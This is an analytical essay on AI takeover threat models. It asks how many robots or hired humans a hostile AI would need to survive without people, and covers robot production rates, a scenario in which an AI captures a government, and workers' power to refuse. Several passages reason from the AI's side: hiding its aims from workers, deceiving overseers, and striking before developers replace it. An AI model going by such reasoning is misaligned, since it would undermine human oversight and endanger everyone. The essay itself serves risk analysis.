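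AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in a post about sudden extinction that an AI would probably destroy itself if it killed everyone before it could run power plants and make chips without them. Power plants need staff and spare parts. The advanced chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and the knowledge to replace them is scattered among engineers around the world. So an AI that could run everything except the chip plants would have only a few years to get those plants working. TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona plant into volume production, even with all its suppliers in business.

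The AI could test its skills in advance, but AI Impacts expects people to notice. It is much easier to see that an AI is making chips or running its own electric grid than to tell whether it is lying about its intentions.

A handful of solar-powered computers and remote-controlled robots might conceivably survive by salvaging chips and panels from empty cities and repairing one another. They could then rebuild industry over many decades, since solar panels last a long time and no people would be left to interfere. But a single fault that the robots couldn't fix might end the project. An AI that cares about the distant future has little reason to take that risk while people are still willing to run the power stations for wages.

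Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar conclusion about what extinction requires. According to The Sociable, they studied nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases. In each case, the AI would have to intend extinction, have access to key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to survive without human maintainers. One of the researchers argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people think. For an AI with few robots, surviving without human maintainers is a large part of the difficulty, and it can't meet that requirement by hiring people.

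Even an AI that passed Cotra's test might have reasons to wait. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three levels of automation in the industries that produce and run AI. At "adequacy", machines alone could produce something, but output would still fall catastrophically without humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial at supremacy, because every country would rely on a fully automated military. At bare adequacy, an AI would lose much more by getting rid of people.

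Robots may not be the only route to an AI takeover. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. That would make the number of humanoid robots almost irrelevant. In their Asterisk conversation, she and Lee disagree about how quickly any intelligence could discover such technology. Lee thinks it plausible that replacing the human body would take a different kind of technology and decades of work.

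### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and would more likely than not arrive within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee both say that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, and part of their disagreement is about why. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, in which case better AI could quickly improve existing robots. Lee puts more weight on the robots' bodies. He points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

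Lee also points to how slowly existing robots have spread. Six years before the conversation, he watched small delivery robots bring lunch to students at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving taxis work, but Lee expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless. He thinks it could take ten to twenty years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to the hundreds of millions that might be needed.

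The delivery robots are weak evidence because Lee says the business wasn't very profitable. A robot that could do most manual jobs would attract far more investment. Waymo is a better comparison, since it belongs to one of the world's richest companies and still had to expand city by city. But companies using robots in chip plants and data centres wouldn't have to convince the public that the robots can drive safely. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the machines were capable.

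Their median dates, which are forty years apart, are both for AI that can operate without any human help. Cotra thinks AI could take control before it reaches that point, so the gap doesn't imply that they disagree by forty years about when a takeover could happen.

### A thousand workers or tens of millions

Because full self-sufficiency would come late, Cotra suggests tracking weaker milestones first. One is the point at which a thousand guided workers with cameras and earpieces could keep the AI population going. In her picture, millions of robots would do most of the work and the humans would do the odd jobs left over, as people do in almost fully automated factories today.

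Lee accepts that guided workers could sustain an AI well before robots could, but he estimates that it would need tens of millions of them, and later gives a range from millions to hundreds of millions. He thinks it would need so many because the work is spread across many places, and robots might do 99% of a task but still need someone there for the remaining 1%. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine when the robot gets stuck. Someone also has to be on site to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable.

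A rough calculation supports Lee against the figure of a thousand workers. Suppose that 100,000 mines, power stations, factories and depots each need one person on hand at all hours. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends and holidays. The AI would need about 500,000 workers, even if each touched a machine for only ten minutes a shift. A thousand workers could cover only 200 posts.

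The AI could reduce the number of workers it needs by tolerating delays. If a stuck robot can wait three days, one travelling crew can look after dozens of sites. The AI could also keep large stocks of spare parts, close mines it doesn't need, and redesign equipment so that robots can repair it. But the remaining workers would need food, housing and medical care, so the AI would have to maintain more of the economy than its own chips require. An industrial base resembling today's seems more likely to need hundreds of thousands of people than a thousand, though nobody has counted the jobs.

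Lee also objects that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could use a thousand humanoid robots, even if they broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. An AI that had reduced its need to a thousand essential people would therefore be close to needing none, and hiring them would save it little time.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts that. Cotra wants researchers to map who does what in the industries behind AI and track how the number falls. She thinks the difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal for takeover, because an AI might find a thousand willing or frightened people without any government's help. At $50,000 each, a thousand workers would cost $50 million a year and thirty million would cost $1.5 trillion. An AI would have a hard time paying or threatening thirty million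 people without controlling a state.

### People who build the first robots

An AI would need robots to do without people, and hired workers could build those robots. All the humanoid robots on sale today come from factories with human staff, so some human labour is unavoidable at the start. An AI with money could try to make this stage much shorter.

In September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, described to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez how a rich company with superintelligent AI would build up a robot workforce. It would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots. It would also make machine tools and robots for mining and construction, so that each factory could help build the next. At first it would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, where AI would coach unskilled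 workers through each step by phone. Robots would gradually replace them.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimates how many robots the world's car plants could make if converted, following similar arguments the researcher Carl Shulman had made for years. Todd starts from about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and conversion wastes half of the capacity, the plants could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the plants might reach that rate in under five years.

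Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make, and Todd says that some other component might be the limit. Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for that component in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in their calculation needs six reducers of one type, called planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids if none are used for anything else. Making a billion robots a year would take about 2,000 times as many reducers.

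Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers, since making them does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is then clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume human managers and workers throughout, so an AI that organised the work better might expand production faster.

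The workforce would be small. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, followed by 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. Even if 160,000 people worked at once for $50,000 a year each, their wages would total $8 billion a year. These figures exclude the people who make the reducers, steel and electricity, which is one reason Kokotajlo's plan involves millions of workers.

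Converting a plant is also fairly quick. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take six to ten months for a large American car plant, and Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. But a converted plant may produce far less than its capacity. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the American company Agility Robotics has a factory that can build more than 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate its actual output at 150 to 500.

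Kokotajlo compares the build-up to wartime aircraft production. In a comment on a forum copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he guessed from a brief search that combat aircraft output rose tenfold in one or two years and then doubled every year. Denain and Rivière found slower growth for American fighters, about 2.8-fold a year during the war. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about two and a quarter years.

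### What the bridge saves

The number of years that hired labour saves depends mostly on how fast robots would otherwise multiply. Suppose 10,000 capable robots exist and an AI needs 10 million. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take about ten years if the number doubled every year. If the AI instead hired people to build the first million in two years, going from 1 million to 10 million would take another 3.3 doublings, and the total would fall to about 5.3 years.

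| Robot doubling time | From 10,000 to 10 million without a hiring drive | If people build the first million in 2 years | If people build the first million in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 year | 10.0 years | 5.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 2 years | 19.9 years | 8.6 years | 10.6 years |

If robot numbers would grow slowly without the hiring drive, the drive saves a decade or more. If they would double every six months, as humanoid production recently has according to Denain and Rivière, a four-year drive would be slower than going without one. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

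Two years for the first million robots is somewhat optimistic. If converting a plant takes eight months and the supply of reducers then limits world production to 500,000 humanoids a year, the first million would take about two years and eight months. The total would then be six years instead of 5.3. More reducer factories would shorten it.

Ten million robots may or may not be enough. A robot working at human speed almost nonstop would work about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so 10 million could do the work of 40 million people. At half that speed, they could do the work of 20 million. Both figures are in the range that Cotra and Lee have in mind for today, but they are based only on hours and speed, and they hold only if robots can do every job.

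Breakdowns could make the number of working robots much smaller. Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years, so factories producing 10 million a year could keep 30 million in service. Lee worries about a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If nobody could repair such robots, the same factories would keep fewer than 200,000 working at a time.

The example also assumes that someone has already designed a robot worth copying. If Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle, an AI could order a million clumsy humanoids early and improve them later with a software update. If Lee is right about hands and durability, the early robots would have the wrong bodies and much of the hired work would be wasted, so the AI would gain little by hiring before the research was finished.

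### When workers stop

An AI that relies on people gives them some power over it. They can quit one at a time, strike together, or help a government that wants to close its factories. Higher pay prevents most resignations, but it works less well on people who have learned that they are helping to disempower everyone, including their own families.

When workers refuse would matter more than how many refuse. If the AI's aim became known at the end of the second year in the example above and every worker left, the AI would have a million robots, too few to run the mines, power stations and reducer factories. If the secret lasted until the end of the fifth year, the AI would have 8 million. Whether that would be enough depends on how many jobs still need a person, which is not known.

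A small group of workers can be enough to stop the build-up of robots. If only a few thousand people know how to make a certain gearbox, the AI can't replace them with new applicants. Having many robots would also help less if they had not yet learned the jobs people were refusing to do.

Workers may refuse to build robots for reasons unrelated to a takeover. In October 2024, a strike by about 45,000 American dockworkers, partly over automation, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Employees in a car plant converted to make robots could see that they were building their replacements. Todd mentions that a massive backlash could keep robots out of many uses.

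But most people would have no special reason to refuse to help until they knew about the plan. Robot factories are legal, and investors are eager to pay for them. An employee who objects to robots in general can quit, but someone who needs the money will probably replace her. So dependence on workers protects humanity only if people learn in time what the work is for. In earlier secret projects, large workforces stayed unaware for long periods.

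### With a government on its side

An AI that controlled a government could make refusal much harder. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes a scenario in which an AI gains power in one country through human puppets, such as an elected leader who follows its advice. The AI builds robots there, starting with humanoids that operate existing machinery. It then attacks the other countries with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. The scenario was deliberately written without nanotechnology or extreme superintelligence.

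An AI backed by a state could grant itself permits, ban strikes, conscript workers and describe the factories as national defence. This answers most of Lee's objections to a secret base, but it wouldn't make people obey completely. Britain restricted strikes during the Second World War, but miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent walked out illegally in January 1942. Magistrates fined about a thousand of them and jailed three union officials. The miners stayed out, and the government soon released the officials. A harsher state might have broken the strike, but it would still have needed people who knew how to mine coal.

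The essay's guess is that building the robots might take around a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. That looks far too short, because the essay also says that the robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and in Binder's model, doubling energy production even once takes several years. No single country makes all the equipment for advanced chips, so a captured state that alarmed other countries could lose its suppliers before it could replace them.

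Rivalry between countries would also help the AI. Binder argues that a ban on robots in one American state would just move the factories to a neighbouring state, and that a ban in the United States alone would give China a much larger industrial base. Even a joint ban would need every other country to comply. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, so governments would have a strong reason to build quickly. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage and whether one country could eventually outgrow all the others combined.

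Governments racing one another might well protect the factories from strikes even if no AI had captured those governments. But this rivalry also has drawbacks for a hostile AI, because rival countries watch each other's industry closely, run their own AI systems, and may attack a neighbour whose arsenal is growing too fast.

Citizens would also lose influence as the robots spread. Binder points out that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their citizens. A general strike would worry a government much less if machines produced most of its income and did most of its fighting.

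### Waiting for the robots

An AI could also avoid a confrontation by waiting. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, argues that an AI would be in no hurry once humans had lost control, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. People could keep the power stations running under its rule until robots were ready to replace them, whether that took Cotra's ten years or Lee's fifty.

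This reply works well for an AI that already has secure control, but an AI without it risks more by waiting. Its developers may replace it with a newer model that has different goals, rival systems may grow stronger, and people may find better ways to detect deception. An AI that expected to be replaced within a year could not count on benefiting from robots that arrived in ten years.

A shortage of robots could cause a long delay if the AI aims to do without people, and a shorter one if it needs to build a rival industrial base. The shortage would cause very little delay if the AI gained control of institutions whose human staff kept coming to work. Even then, people could take back some control by refusing to work, as long as they could organise and the AI still needed them.
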